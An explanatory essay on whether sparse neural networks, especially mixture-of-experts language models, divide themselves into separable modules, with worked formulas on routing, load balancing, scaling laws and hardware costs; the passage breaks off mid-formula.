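# Will sparsity make large neural networks modular, or will modules have to be engineered?

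## What do sparsity and modularity mean in a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program built from many simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a number called a weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function to produce its activation. Training adjusts the weights little by little so that the network makes fewer errors on the training examples. Most of today's language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

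In a dense network, every weight is used to process every token, so adding weights increases the computation per token. Developers have therefore turned to sparse networks, in which only a fraction of the weights exist, or only a fraction are used for a given input. Some researchers expect large sparse networks to divide into specialised parts that people could inspect, switch off or reuse individually. Others think that useful parts will appear only if somebody designs them or at least trains for them. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "sparse" and "modular" each cover several properties, and a network can have one of these without the others.

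### Weight, activation and expert sparsity

Weight sparsity means that most of the possible connections in a network are missing because their weights are zero. A layer that links 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons has a million possible weights. If only one in a thousand differs from zero, each neuron receives one input on average, whatever text the network is processing. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to about this level of sparsity in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero.

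Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons respond to a given input, though all the connections stay in place. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns every negative total into zero. In a layer of 1,000 such neurons, perhaps 30 give a nonzero output for one word and a different 30 for the next. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) found that only 3.0% of activations were nonzero in the feed-forward layers of T5-Base, a Google language model. *BitSparse* (2026) reports about 7% in the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H-8B, a newer model with eight billion weights. Li and colleagues also found sparse activations in networks they had trained on random labels or random inputs, so this sparsity is not evidence that a network has learned real divisions in its data.

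Many current language models use smoother functions than ReLU, with outputs that often come close to zero without reaching it. Sparsity in these models is better measured by how many small activations can be removed without much loss of performance. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) removed the smallest activations and found the largest share a model could lose while keeping 99% of its performance. That share tended to rise with model size.

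Expert sparsity switches whole blocks of neurons on and off together. A mixture of experts (MoE) is a network whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned function, the router, that picks a few of them for each token. If a layer has 128 experts and runs 8 per token, it uses a sixteenth of its expert weights for each token. Developers report both a model's total parameters, meaning all its weights, and its active parameters, meaning the weights used for one token. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters as a typical pair, so each token uses about 5.5% of the weights. Almost none of the 671 billion weights is zero, however, so Gao and colleagues class MoE models as "weight-dense".

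### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

The modern MoE layer goes back to Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, who put up to thousands of experts between the layers of an older kind of language model. In a transformer the MoE layer usually takes the place of the feed-forward part, and each expert is itself a feed-forward network. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, set out the steps. The layer receives a token as a list of numbers, $x$. The router multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights and obtains one score, $h_i(x)$, for each of the $N$ experts. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

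$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j(x)}}$$

The layer then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities, a set $\mathcal{T}$, runs only those, and adds up their outputs $E_i(x)$ in proportion to the probabilities:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts, whose scores for some token are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k = 2$, the layer runs the first two experts, multiplies their outputs by 0.64 and 0.24, and adds the results. It does not run the other two. Shazeer and colleagues discarded the low scores before the softmax, so that the remaining weights add up to one (0.73 and 0.27 in this example), while Fedus and colleagues found that a single expert per token was enough. In both designs the probabilities multiply the experts' outputs, so training can adjust the router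 along with the rest of the network. If a larger contribution from an expert would have reduced the error, training raises that expert's score for similar tokens.

Some models add shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, argued that without them many experts would each have to learn the same common knowledge. With $n_s$ shared experts $E^{(s)}_j$, the output becomes

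$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{n_s} E^{(s)}_j(x) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Dai and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek also split the experts into smaller ones and ran more of them at once. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while choosing 8 out of 64 smaller ones allows more than four billion with the same amount of computation. They wanted each expert to specialise more, but no term in these formulas refers to a subject such as law or chemistry. Each expert starts with random weights, and what it learns to do depends on which tokens happen to reach it.

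Without some correction the routing tends to degenerate. Shazeer and colleagues saw their router settle on the same few experts, because an expert that receives more tokens learns faster and then attracts still more. The name for the end state is routing collapse. Most of the experts then get too little training to be of use, and if they sit on separate chips, a few chips do the work while the others wait. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that developers add to the model's prediction error during training. In the version of Fedus and colleagues it is

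$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \cdot N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of the tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the router's mean probability for that expert over the batch, and $\alpha$ is a small constant, 0.01 in their experiments. If the token shares and mean probabilities agree, the sum is a sum of squares, which is smallest when all the experts have an equal share. It then equals $1/N$, and the factor $N$ scales it to 1 however many experts there are. With four experts, the penalty before scaling by $\alpha$ is 1 under even use and 4 if one expert takes every token with certainty. The token shares change in jumps, so they provide no useful gradient, but the mean probabilities change smoothly. The penalty therefore adjusts the router through $P_i$, and it pushes hardest against the experts that have the most tokens.

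When each token goes to several experts, Dai and colleagues divide the token counts by the number of experts per token to keep the scale the same. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of DeepSeek's models, describes a later variant in which each expert has a bias that helps balance the load at the top-$k$ step. All these rules concern each expert's total load, so if French and algebra were equally common in a batch, a router could satisfy the penalty by sending all the French to one expert and all the algebra to another, or by sending each expert a random half of both.

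### From one token to a whole document

Sparsity for each token does not carry over to longer stretches of text. Take a layer with 128 experts, 8 of them active per token, and assume that routing is uniform and that each token's experts are independent of the last token's. A given expert then sits out any one token with probability $1 - 8/128$, or 0.9375. The probability that it sits out all the tokens of a 100-token document, about the length of a paragraph, is

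$$\left(1 - \tfrac{8}{128}\right)^{100} \approx 0.0016$$

which is 0.16%. On average 127.8 of the 128 experts run at least once. Ten tokens are enough to bring in about 61 of them, and 50 tokens about 123. A model that runs 6% of its experts at each step can still need nearly all of them to read one paragraph.

Real routing is neither uniform nor independent. The tokens of a document share a topic, and a router that sent related tokens to the same experts would leave many others idle for the whole document. The calculation is a baseline for judging whether that happens. It seems to happen little in ordinary MoE models. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) observe in *EMO* that the tokens of a single input activate different experts, so a task uses most or all of them.

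### Structure, specialisation and separability

In *Configurable Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) name independence, specificity and composability as the core characteristics of modularity. A car's gearbox is designed with all three, since it is a separate object with one job and standard fittings. Part of a trained network can have some of these characteristics without the others, so each needs its own test.

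Structural modularity is a matter of wiring. A network has it if groups of neurons are densely connected inside and only weakly connected to the rest. The test is to look for clusters in the weights. Researchers treat the network as a graph, with neurons as points and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of the lines, and an algorithm then divides the points into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ so as to make the "normalised cut" small. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the formula:

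$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \overline{X_i})}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

The numerator of the normalised cut is the total strength of the lines that leave a group. The denominator is the total strength of the lines touching each neuron in the group, summed over those neurons. For two groups of four neurons, with lines of strength 1 between all neurons in the same group and 0.1 between all neurons in different groups, the normalised cut is about 0.12. It rises to about 0.57 if the lines between the groups also have strength 1. As a control, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) compares the trained network with 50 copies in which the weights within each layer are shuffled. If the trained network scores lower than the shuffled copies, the difference comes from how its weights are arranged, not just from how large they are.

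Functional specialisation means that different parts of a network do different jobs, regardless of how they are connected. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a system is specialised to some degree if a function "consistently recruits only a sub-component" of it. Researchers test for this by recording the neurons on two kinds of input and checking whether different ones respond. The parts need not correspond to subjects such as chemistry. A network would also be specialised if one group of neurons handled commas and another handled verb endings.

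A part of a network is separable if people can use, remove or replace it with little effect on what the other parts do. To test this, researchers set the activations of some neurons to zero or, like Gao and colleagues, freeze them at their average value, and then measure performance on each task again. A stricter test removes everything except one part and checks whether that part still does its job. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, take their standard from neuroscience. It is called double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A but not task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. They point out that researchers usually use differences in activity as a proxy.

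A toy network shows how these properties differ. It has eight neurons, four in group A and four in group B, and returns either the sum of two numbers or the larger of them, whichever is requested.

- Suppose that no connection runs between A and B, but that the output adds a contribution from each group and training has spread both tasks over both. The wiring is as modular as it can be. Both groups are nevertheless active on both tasks, and deleting either one spoils both answers.
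- Suppose that A's activity varies only during sums and B's only during comparisons, but that dense connections join them and A depends on a steady background signal from B. A recording of activity would find the specialisation at once. Delete B, and the sums fail too.
- Suppose that A and B are duplicates, each able to do both tasks, with an output that needs only one of them. Either can go without loss, though neither is specialised in anything.

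Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained a network that behaves much like the first of these cases. It had two modules of 25 neurons, and each module received an image of one handwritten digit. Which digit was the right answer depended on whether the two had the same parity, so each module could in principle read its own digit and pass the other a single bit. They varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present, and measured structure with a standard score, $Q = (1-p)/(2(1+p))$, which runs from 0 for full connection to 0.5 for none. At $Q = 0.4$, about one in nine of the possible cross-connections remains. Even above that level the modules specialised only weakly, and specialisation rose sharply only when hardly any cross-connections were left. Three separate measures, including one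 based on removing a module, gave the same result. The network is tiny and its task artificial, but one counterexample is enough to show that clustered wiring does not guarantee specialised parts.

### Superposition

Superposition also complicates tests on individual neurons. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron responds to several unrelated features. For example, two neurons can store three features as directions 120 degrees apart in the plane of their joint activity. When one feature is on, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, and a threshold can discard the negative readings. When two features are on, each reads only 0.5, so the arrangement suits features that seldom occur together. In Gao and colleagues' version of the superposition hypothesis, a dense model approximates a much larger sparse network whose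 computations are untangled.

A network can have modules even if its individual neurons serve several tasks. Saha and colleagues trained small networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to separate two that have no computation in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks that used the tanh activation function, only 30% of neurons clearly favoured one task, and removing neurons according to the task they favoured gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. They then let a "part" be a set of directions in the joint activity of all the neurons, rather than a group of neurons. The score rose to 0.37 when they only rotated the axes, and to 0.47 with a more flexible change of coordinates. Networks that used the softplus activation function scored 0.59 on plain groups of neurons. The two tasks were a favourable pair and the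 search for directions used the correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how common such parts are in larger networks.

### Organic, encouraged and engineered modules

Modules also differ in how much people did to create them. Organic modularity appears in ordinary training, with no rule aimed at producing it. Encouraged modularity comes from a rule meant to make modules form, but training determines what each module contains. For example, Wang and colleagues' EMO model adds a rule to the standard MoE layer, limiting each document to a pool of experts. In engineered modularity, people set the modules' boundaries, contents or roles. A developer might sort the training data into mathematics, code and medicine, train one expert on each and combine the experts in a single model.

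Xiao and colleagues draw a similar line between "emergent bricks", which form while a model learns from its general training data, and "customized bricks", which developers build afterwards for a particular purpose. They count the experts of an MoE as emergent, though with human-defined boundaries. Ordinary MoE models span the grades because engineers fix the number and size of the experts, while training determines what each one learns. Engineers also add a load-balancing loss, but they do so to even out the use of experts, not to create modules. If the experts of an ordinary MoE divided by subject, or if some group of them could run without the rest, that modularity would be organic, the kind that the forecast of self-dividing models predicts.

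## Why might sparse models become modular without design?

Most AI models in 2021 did one job and used all their weights to do it. That year, in Google's *Introducing Pathways*, Jeff Dean, now the company's chief scientist, proposed a single model for thousands or millions of tasks, in which each task would activate only a small path through the network. Nobody would have to decide which part did what, because the model "dynamically learns which parts of the network are good at which tasks". Dean had sketched a similar design in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019), with learned routing between components of different structures. He hoped such a model could learn a new task from only a few examples by drawing on what it had already learned for related ones.

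Dean predicted functional specialisation. He also wanted a model that could combine its capabilities for new tasks, but he didn't say whether anyone could take a part out and use it alone.

Google also gave the name Pathways to its training software, so it is easy to overestimate how much the company has tested the idea. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a review, lists PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, among the first models trained with that software. But PaLM was a dense model, as the independent writer Gwern Branwen notes in his essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), so its success is not evidence either way on whether sparse models divide themselves into modules.

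### What Dean wants to grow and what he wants to build

Dean returned to the idea in February 2025, in a joint interview with Noam Shazeer, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. He said that MoE models have a little of the brain's division into specialised areas but are "still very structured". Their experts are all the same size, and the paths through them merge again very quickly. He would prefer a "more organic growth of expertise", with long branches for mathematics that stay separate from the branches for pictures of cats. Developers would still decide where the model should grow, by adding capacity where they wanted more expertise and letting the model learn more there.

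When Dean said in the interview, "I'd like that to emerge organically", he was talking about the density of connections across hardware, not predicting that modules would form by themselves. He had just explained that a network should have a great many connections within each chip, where they use few resources, fewer to a neighbouring chip and fewer still to distant ones. It should send only the most important information between pods (large groups of linked chips) or between metropolitan areas. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that this pattern would emerge organically, and Dean agreed that he would like it to. Dean said nobody knows the right proportions in advance, so developers should "let the hardware dictate things a little bit". For instance, if data from one place always arrived early, the system should add connections there until the data arrived just in time.

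A network like that would be structurally modular, with clusters that match the boundaries of chips and buildings. But nothing in the proposal would make a cluster correspond to a subject or let it run alone. Béna and Goodman found that clustered wiring does not even guarantee specialisation.

In the same interview, Dean also described engineered modules. A small team that cared about certain languages would collect good training data, train a piece of a model on it and attach the piece to a larger model. He imagined "100 teams around Google" doing this, partly because separate teams could work in parallel. Dean said Google still needed evidence that this was the right way to work. He added that Google trained its Gemini models on the Pathways software but did not yet use some of the capabilities he had in mind.

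Later in 2025, in *LIVE*, an onstage conversation hosted by Sequoia Capital, he called the sparsity of current models "incredibly regular". He wanted some paths through a model to use 100 or 1,000 times as much compute as others, and parts that could grow or be compressed as needed. He said the main obstacle is that the present approach works so well that it is hard to abandon.

By February 2026 his position had not changed much. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* he said that general models would beat specialised ones in most cases, but he also wanted "more modular models". His examples were a set of 200 languages, a robotics module and a healthcare module, all "knitted together" with a base model. These views are compatible if the modules are additions to a strong general model. But the healthcare module would be trained on a large body of health data that somebody had selected,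 so it is another engineered module.

Researchers who took up the Pathways idea have also tended to build modules. *DiPaCo* (2024) cites the motivation given in Dean's post and describes a system in which each worker trains one path through a set of shared modules. *Multipath agents for modular multitask ML systems* (2023) continues a series of papers, some co-written by Dean, on systems that many contributors could extend indefinitely. Dean has not gone as far as predicting that an ordinary MoE will divide itself by subject. That prediction appears as a hypothesis to test in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), which calls it a "tempting structural story" that families of experts might each handle a capability, such as mathematics, or a language.

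### Four premises

In its strong form, the forecast is that large sparse models will divide themselves into parts that people can use separately. It needs four premises:

1. Cost makes large models sparse.
2. Sparse use makes the parts of a model specialise.
3. Specialised parts are separable.
4. Nobody needs to design the parts.

Each premise can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole forecast about a 41% chance.

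**Cost.** This premise would fail if dense models gave better results for the same money, or if the developers of the largest models went back to them. Google claimed in 2021 that two of its sparse models, GShard and Switch Transformer, used less than a tenth of the energy of similarly sized dense models and were just as accurate. That comparison favors the sparse models, because a dense model of the same total size uses every weight for every token. The research institute Epoch AI estimates a smaller saving. Its rule of thumb for generating short texts is that an 8-way sparse model costs about as much to run as a dense model half its size. By that rule, an MoE with 80 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, costs about as much to run as a dense model with 40 billion. The cost is higher than the active parameter count suggests partly because a server handling many requests at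 once reads all the experts from memory, as Shazeer explained in the interview.

A saving of half is still a strong incentive, but it favours whichever form of sparsity suits the available chips. The lecture slides *Efficient Mixture of Experts Models* give hardware fit as the reason for choosing MoE over scattered zero weights, which are similarly efficient in theory. The premise about cost can therefore hold for a kind of sparsity that does little to make models modular.

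The feedback loop behind routing collapse may explain how experts specialise. An expert that happens to predict French slightly better than the others receives more French and improves at it, while the load-balancing penalty steers other text to other experts. Small accidents at the start of training can therefore grow into lasting differences. The same loop would work just as well for commas as for French, so the resulting specialties need not be subjects like law or chemistry. Shazeer recalled from his first MoE paper an expert that received words for cylindrical objects, and Dean mentioned one that was very good at dates.

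To confirm the premise, researchers would have to show that the kinds of text experts receive differ more than they would under random assignment. To show that experts divide text by subject, they would also have to show that a word such as "cell" goes to different experts in a biology paper and in a report on prisons. Otherwise, the router may be sorting by word rather than by topic. The premise would be doubtful if experts received much the same mixture of text, or if they could be swapped without hurting performance.

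Experiments on small networks partly support this idea. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021) reports that two dense sub-networks specialise when they have to communicate through sparse connections. However, the network was already divided in two by design, so the result doesn't show whether sparsity would create such a division.

*Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) comes closer to Dean's proposal, because its experts differ in how much computation they use. The route that uses the least is a skip connection, which passes the signal on without processing it. The researchers recorded which experts a model used on each task and grouped the tasks with similar patterns. In their final model, the Mixture-of-Pathways, several groups of more than 20 tasks shared pathways, while many small groups had their own. The model mostly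 used the skip connections before a stimulus appeared and, on some tasks, used more complex experts afterwards. However, the paper concludes that pathways "do not automatically develop from a heterogeneous mixture of experts", so one of the changes Dean asks for did not produce the division by itself.

**Separability.** An expert may receive nearly all the mathematics and still be useless without the others, so testing this premise requires removing experts. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* sets out a strict version of this test. The researchers grouped experts into families by routing and wrote down each family's supposed role before removing anything. An effect counted only if it was selective and larger than the effect of removing the same number of random experts.

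The logic fits in one line. Let $D_t(S)$ be the fall in performance on task $t$ after the removal of a set of experts $S$. For a family $F$ and random sets $R$ of the same size, the excess damage is

$$\Delta_t(F) = D_t(F) - \overline{D_t(R)}$$

where the bar means an average over the random sets. Suppose that removing a supposed mathematics family costs 30 points on mathematics, 28 on code and 25 on history, while removing random experts costs 5 points on each. The excess damage is then 25, 23 and 20 points. This family matters to everything, so it isn't a mathematics module. Falls of 30, 6 and 5 points would leave an excess of 25, 1 and 0, which is what the forecast requires.

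In the one frontier model that the paper tested, most of the apparent modules did not behave like modules when they were removed, although one for Arabic did. The share of routing that a family of experts received predicted neither how much damage its removal did nor how selective that damage was. Wang and colleagues likewise report that ordinary MoE models get much worse when restricted to a subset of experts for a domain. Both results are evidence that experts can specialise without being separable.

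The decisive test of whether modules form without design is to compare models trained in the ordinary way with similar models that have an added rule or deliberately divided data. If separable parts appear in the ordinary models, and appear more clearly as those models get larger and sparser, the forecast is right. If they appear only after somebody adds a rule, sparsity alone was not enough. EMO, the model from Wang and colleagues, is an intermediate case. Its document rule encourages modularity but needs no "human-defined priors", meaning that nobody has to tell the model what the domains are. A success for EMO is evidence that people need not choose what the modules contain, but may have to make them form.

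### The brain and the bitter lesson

Dean's argument for the forecast is mostly an analogy with the brain. He wrote in 2021 that a brain has close to a hundred billion neurons, but a person relies on a small fraction of them to read a sentence. In the Sequoia conversation he connected this with energy, saying that the brain runs on about 20 watts partly because the part that knows Shakespeare's poetry is not active while a person is worrying about a reversing garbage truck. If the brain developed specialised areas under pressure to save energy, a large artificial learning system under similar pressure might do the same.

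The brain shows that sparse activity, specialisation and great ability can coexist. It is weaker evidence that sparsity alone produces specialisation, because evolution had a very long time to shape the brain's layout before any individual brain began to learn. Researchers disagree about how much of that layout comes from genes and how much from learning. If much of it comes from genes, the brain is closer to an engineered system than the analogy suggests. Brain areas also keep exchanging signals over long distances, unlike the experts in an MoE layer. Dean warned against copying the brain exactly, since silicon and living tissue have very different characteristics. The part of the analogy that carries over best may be the penalty on long connections, which researchers have tried imposing on small networks.

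The other main argument draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge, by a large margin, over 70 years of AI research. He attributed this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Researchers who treat their computing budget as fixed can improve a system only by building in what they know, which helps until a general method with far more computation overtakes their system. By the same reasoning, a developer who divides a network into modules for law, medicine and code is building in a guess about how knowledge divides. Training on enough data should find a better division, perhaps one that no person would think of.

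Google's work on International Mathematical Olympiad problems fits the pattern. In the 2026 interview, Dean said the company first used a specialised geometry model and a system that translated problems into Lean, a formal language for proofs. Google then switched to one general model, roughly the version it offers to the public, with somewhat more computation per problem.

Sutton's argument gives more reason to doubt engineered modules than to expect organic ones. It concerns which methods perform best, and the best-performing network might be one whose parts nobody can separate. Even when structure is found by computation, as Sutton would recommend, it can lose to plain scale. Researchers spent years using computers to search automatically for better network architectures, and Gwern judges that effort a waste compared with simply enlarging a standard model.

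### The price of communication

Gwern also raised an objection to the MoE models of the Switch Transformer era that bears on the analogy with the brain. He argued that those models are efficient because their experts work in isolation. In the formula for an MoE layer, each output $E_i(x)$ depends only on the token $x$ and not on what other experts compute, so the experts can sit on different chips and run at the same time. But each expert must then handle its share of the problem without using the others' results. Developers could add channels between experts, or let a token go back and forth among them, but every addition loses some of the efficiency that made the design attractive.

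If a layer sends a token to eight experts on eight other chips, it needs eight transfers out and eight back. If each expert also sent one message to each of the other seven, that would add 56 transfers per token in every layer. Transfers use a lot of energy. Dean put the energy for one multiplication at less than a picojoule and the energy for moving data across a single chip at up to a thousand picojoules, which doesn't include moving data between chips.

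Part of the objection is now out of date. Gwern thought that MoE models of this kind were probably a diversion from scaling dense ones, but by 2022 he allowed that sparsity "may finally start to be genuinely useful", since it made little sense to run identical weights over video frames and Python code. MoE has since become a standard design for large models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek's models. In a later note to the same essay, he says he was right about the original design, because the leading MoEs of 2025 combine many small experts with dense cores and are "scarcely recognizable" as relatives of Switch Transformer. This is only partly convincing, because these models still rely on a router to choose experts for each token.

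Small experts and a shared core improve an MoE, but the trade-off remains because they don't open any channel between the experts within a layer. Experts do affect one another from layer to layer, because the model adds their outputs together and passes the result on. Dean's complaint that the paths merge too quickly is about this mixing, while Gwern's is about the isolation before it, and both descriptions fit the same model. The mixing may also make the parts hard to separate, since experts in later layers train on the combined output of many earlier ones and can come to depend on all of them. Dean's long separate branches would reduce that dependence, but they would also cut the main channel through which experts now share their outputs.

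## What kind of sparsity does cost pressure favour?

Cost has already made the large open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, very sparse. DeepSeek-V3 has the total and active parameter counts that Raschka gave as typical. The French company Mistral has since used nearly the same proportion. It reports 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters for Large 3 (Mistral, 2025), and 119 billion and about 6 billion for Small 4, released in 2026.

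| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | about 6 billion | 5.0% |

Small 4 runs 4 of its 128 experts (3.1%) per token. Its share of active parameters is higher because every token also passes through attention and other parts outside the experts. Large 3 is due to be retired at the end of October 2026, and Mistral says its replacement, Large 4, is also an MoE.

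### The best level of sparsity

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error (its loss) from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) fitted one for MoE models in *Parameters vs FLOPs*. The computation needed for training is roughly $6 N_a D$, where $N_a$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A developer who halves the active parameters can therefore train on twice as many tokens with the same computation.

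Abnar and colleagues found that when they fixed the computation and let the total size vary, the loss fell steadily as the models got sparser. The best models had more total parameters and fewer active ones. When they fixed the total size as well, the loss was lowest at a particular level of sparsity, beyond which too few parameters were active. That level was higher for larger models. On reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same training loss, perhaps because they do less computation per token.

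Abnar and colleagues counted only arithmetic and left out the costs of memory and communication. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, added those costs. The three Amazon researchers first fitted a law of their own to roughly 150 training runs:

$$L = k_0 + k_1 N^{-\alpha} + k_2 D^{-\beta} + k_3 A^{-\lambda} + k_4 A^{-\delta} N^{-\gamma} G^{-\eta}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of parameters, $A$ is the share of them that is active for each token (so the sparsity is $1-A$), and $G$ measures how finely the experts are divided. At $G = 4$, each expert is a quarter as wide as an ordinary feed-forward layer. The other letters are fitted constants. Both terms that contain $A$ grow as a model gets sparser, so sparsity makes a model worse if the number of parameters and the amount of data stay fixed. Sparsity helps only because the computation it saves can be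 used for more parameters or more data.

One of their configurations shows the size of the effect. It has about 330 billion parameters, 14.5 billion of them active, and trains on 1.42 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.39. If 30% of the weights were active instead, with the same 14.5 billion active parameters and the same data, the model would have only 48 billion parameters in total. Training would take the same amount of computation, but the predicted loss would rise to 1.44. Keeping all 330 billion parameters with 30% active would lower the predicted loss to 1.32, but training would take nearly seven times as much computation.

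By this formula alone, the sparsest model in the tested range was always best. That changed when Sarkar and colleagues estimated how much useful arithmetic a real cluster can deliver. On 512 graphics processors (GPUs), the sparsest configuration took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the densest. Models with a sparsity above 0.96 could not finish the planned training in five days on 32 GPUs. Across a range of larger clusters and longer periods, the best sparsity stayed between about 0.915 and 0.963.

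The three models in the table have sparsities of 0.94 to 0.95, inside that range. Some of the agreement may be luck, since the estimates are for one type of Nvidia GPU and one set of training software. The search that chose the 330-billion-parameter model also extrapolated to about 150 times the computation of the largest run used to fit the formula. Sarkar and colleagues then trained four models with up to 250 billion parameters. The predicted ranking by hardware efficiency was correct, but the losses of the two leading models were too close to separate clearly.

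The forecast's first premise, that cost makes large models sparse, therefore looks sound. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also cites work on models with more than 50 billion parameters as evidence that MoE models can match or beat dense ones with the same or less active computation. But none of these scaling laws has a term for what the experts learn, so a model with one expert for chemistry and a model with its chemistry spread across 100 experts can have the same $N$, $D$, $A$ and $G$.

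### Why experts are equal blocks

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shazeer attributed the success of deep learning partly to the fact that arithmetic now takes far fewer resources than moving data. Multiplying two square matrices with $n$ rows takes about $n^3$ multiplications but moves only about $n^2$ numbers. For $n = 1{,}000$, the chip uses each number it fetches in roughly a thousand multiplications. Chip designers have therefore filled their accelerators with units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

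Scattered zeros save such a unit very little. Suppose that 5% of a matrix's weights are nonzero, in random positions, and that the chip works on blocks of 16 by 16. The probability that a block holds nothing but zeros is

$$0.95^{256} \approx 0.000002$$

The chip can skip about two blocks in a million. Even if only one weight in a thousand were nonzero, it would still have to process 23% of the blocks, most of them for a single weight. Software could store only the nonzero weights, but it would also have to record where each one belongs and collect its inputs from scattered addresses, so it would do less arithmetic but more data movement, which is slower. These problems are part of why Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers take so much compute to train. An MoE that runs 5% of its experts skips the other experts' matrices entirely, and the blocks it does process are full.

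The advantage of experts thus seems to come more from hardware than from learning. Abnar and colleagues mention earlier evidence that a similar scaling law also fits networks with individual connections removed.

Hardware also explains why the experts in a layer are the same size. Dean said in the interview that in current models every expert needs about the same amount of computation and receives a batch of about the same size, so that the chips finish together. He would like branches that need very different amounts of computation, but they would have to process parts of a batch at different times, which he considers easier when serving a model than when training it.

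Very small experts are also inefficient, because each does only a small matrix multiplication and the layer spends more of its time sending tokens out and collecting the results. In the simulations by Sarkar and colleagues, models with experts an eighth as wide as an ordinary feed-forward layer used about 8% of the cluster's peak arithmetic, against 13–20% for models with experts half as wide. In their training runs, shrinking the experts lowered the loss until they were a quarter of the ordinary width, after which the benefit levelled off or slightly reversed. Dai and colleagues wanted small experts because they expected them to specialise more, but running costs limit how small developers can make them.

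### Serving many users at once

It is natural to assume that a server never has to touch the experts it doesn't use. Shazeer called this a misconception, because an efficient server processes tokens from many independent requests together. Take a batch of 4,096 tokens and a layer with 128 experts, 8 of them active per token. On average, each expert receives

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 8}{128} = 256$$

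tokens. If routing were random, the probability that a particular expert received none would be about $10^{-115}$. The server reads every expert from memory at every step, and what it saves is arithmetic.

Reading all the experts is efficient because the server uses each weight it fetches for 256 tokens. For a single token, it would fetch eight experts and use each weight once, while Shazeer said modern hardware should perform hundreds of operations per item fetched. A dense layer would use each weight 256 times with a batch of 256 tokens. The MoE layer needs a batch 16 times as large, so serving it cheaply depends on pooling many requests.

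Pooling removes most of the saving that dividing experts by subject might bring. Even if every legal question used only one group of experts and every chemistry question only another, the server would still have to read both groups for a batch containing both kinds of question.

Dividing the experts by subject could even raise the cost. If eight chips hold 16 experts each, an average chip handles 4,096 of the batch's 32,768 visits to experts. If homework questions double the load on the chip that holds the mathematics experts, that chip takes twice as long as planned and the others have to wait for it. A router that spreads every subject across all the chips avoids this delay, whatever people ask about.

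As a remedy, Dean suggested in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that the system could keep several copies of a busy mathematics expert and move rarely used experts, such as one on Tahitian dance, to slower memory. That would make specialised experts cheaper to run if demand for them is predictable, but it assumes the experts have already specialised.

### Load balancing in small and large batches

Uneven loads cause the same waiting during training, and they can also exhaust a chip's memory. Shazeer and colleagues started their networks with nearly equal loads to avoid running out of memory. The load-balancing loss opposes specialisation more or less strongly depending on which tokens it counts together.

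Developers split each training batch, the global batch, into micro-batches that separate groups of chips process. A micro-batch often contains only a few documents. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, pointed out that most open-source training software computed the loss inside each micro-batch and then averaged the results. For $M$ micro-batches and $N$ experts, the penalty is

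$$L_{\text{micro}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{\,j} P_i^{\,j}$$
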